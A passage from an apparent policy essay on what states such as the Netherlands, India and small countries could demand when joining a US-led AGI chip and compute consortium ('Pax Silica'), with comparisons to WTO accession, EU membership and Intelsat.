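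The Dutch record suggests that such a state uses its position cautiously. The Netherlands attended the Pax Silica launch but waited six months to sign so that it could act with its European partners, according to Gore-Langton's *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (2026). When the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in June, he was in Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. Those machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue this year. He said membership would strengthen the country's trading position, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). The dispute continued after the Netherlands joined, and in November the Dutch government formally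 rejected the bill, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports.

ASML's machines need maintenance, so its leverage lasts beyond the sale. Gore-Langton notes that halting maintenance in China could stall a large part of global chip production. But a cut-off would slow new data centres more than those already running. The leverage would shrink once the consortium had enough chips to build AGI, and it could vanish if AGI designed substitutes. Abecassis and colleagues expect AI near human level to speed up improvements in the rest of the supply chain. Taiwan's chip factories give it less leverage than they might seem to, because it relies on American protection and could hardly threaten to stop supplying an American-led project.

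### What a large economy without frontier laboratories could ask for

India was not at the Pax Silica launch. In January 2026 the American ambassador said India would be invited to join, and it signed in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. A year earlier the Biden administration had put India in a middle tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips, a rule the Trump administration dropped in May 2025. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that the new arrangement has no licensing requirement so far. He thinks India will continue to hedge against dependence, and that Washington should assure India it will not withdraw the technology arbitrarily.

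India could ask a consortium for those assurances in writing, with a long notice period, data centres on its own territory and a seat on the board. It can offer a huge market, many engineers and the legitimacy of having the world's most populous country as a member. But Pelc found that WTO entrants with larger markets had to open them further, so the size of India's market may also lead the consortium to demand more.

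India's promise not to train frontier models would be worth less. Its computing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips, so the United States could limit India's training without a promise. The promise would be worth more if India might otherwise join a coalition like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose.

India's leverage would probably end when its firms and public services came to rely on the consortium's models. Unlike a company, a tax office or hospital system that runs on one supplier's AI cannot switch quickly. India's engineers would also give it less bargaining power if AI could do their work. India would therefore do better to settle the terms of withdrawal before it adopted the models widely.

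### What a small dependent state could ask for

Costa Rica and Panama have no AI chips to withhold, and their markets are too small to matter much. They could offer a site, a trade route or a vote for the project at the United Nations. The Philippines, though much larger, is an example of a country offering a site. It signed the Pax Silica declaration and plans an industrial hub in New Clark City, which its president promoted in his annual address in July, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The government still has to develop the site to attract investors.

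A small state could reasonably ask for models at the price members pay, training for its officials, a board seat shared with its neighbours, and an automatic right to any better terms a later entrant obtains. Its chances would be best while the founders were still trying to show that their project had wide support. After that, one more small member would add little. Once the state had signed, it would have almost nothing left to withhold.

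Staying outside might be reasonable, because under MacAskill's plan a non-member in good standing would mainly give up frontier chips and a tiny vote. But that depends on the founders keeping their promises. Pax Silica gives little evidence either way. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that signatories will get help buying American AI products, but the declaration does not stop other states from buying them.

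### Where trade clubs and satellites are poor guides

China negotiated for 15 years to join the WTO, and Montenegro has been negotiating with the EU since 2012. If AI moved as fast as MacAskill and Hadshar consider possible, the most important decisions would be made during an application of that length. Transition periods and reviews every five years would also be too slow to help. Haste could sometimes help applicants, because founders may accept looser terms to get a quick signature, as the United States did when it promised to renegotiate Intelsat.

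The military stakes of AGI are also much higher. Intelsat's satellites were mainly commercial, and armed forces built separate systems. AGI would have both commercial and military uses, so the founders would have reason to keep secrets from late members who might not be loyal. Outsiders would also have reasons to use force that Norway never had over the single market. The higher stakes could improve the terms for a state with nuclear weapons or strong cyber forces and worsen them for everyone else.

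Finally, an AGI monopoly might not last. A spy can copy model weights, and a rival with enough chips can train its own model, whereas nobody can steal the EU's market. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, until regional systems and cables broke it. If an AGI monopoly ended sooner, outsiders could wait and then join on easier terms, or not join at all. If it lasted and the world-government argument were right, the founders could stop outsiders from ever building an alternative, which no trade club or satellite organisation has been able to do.
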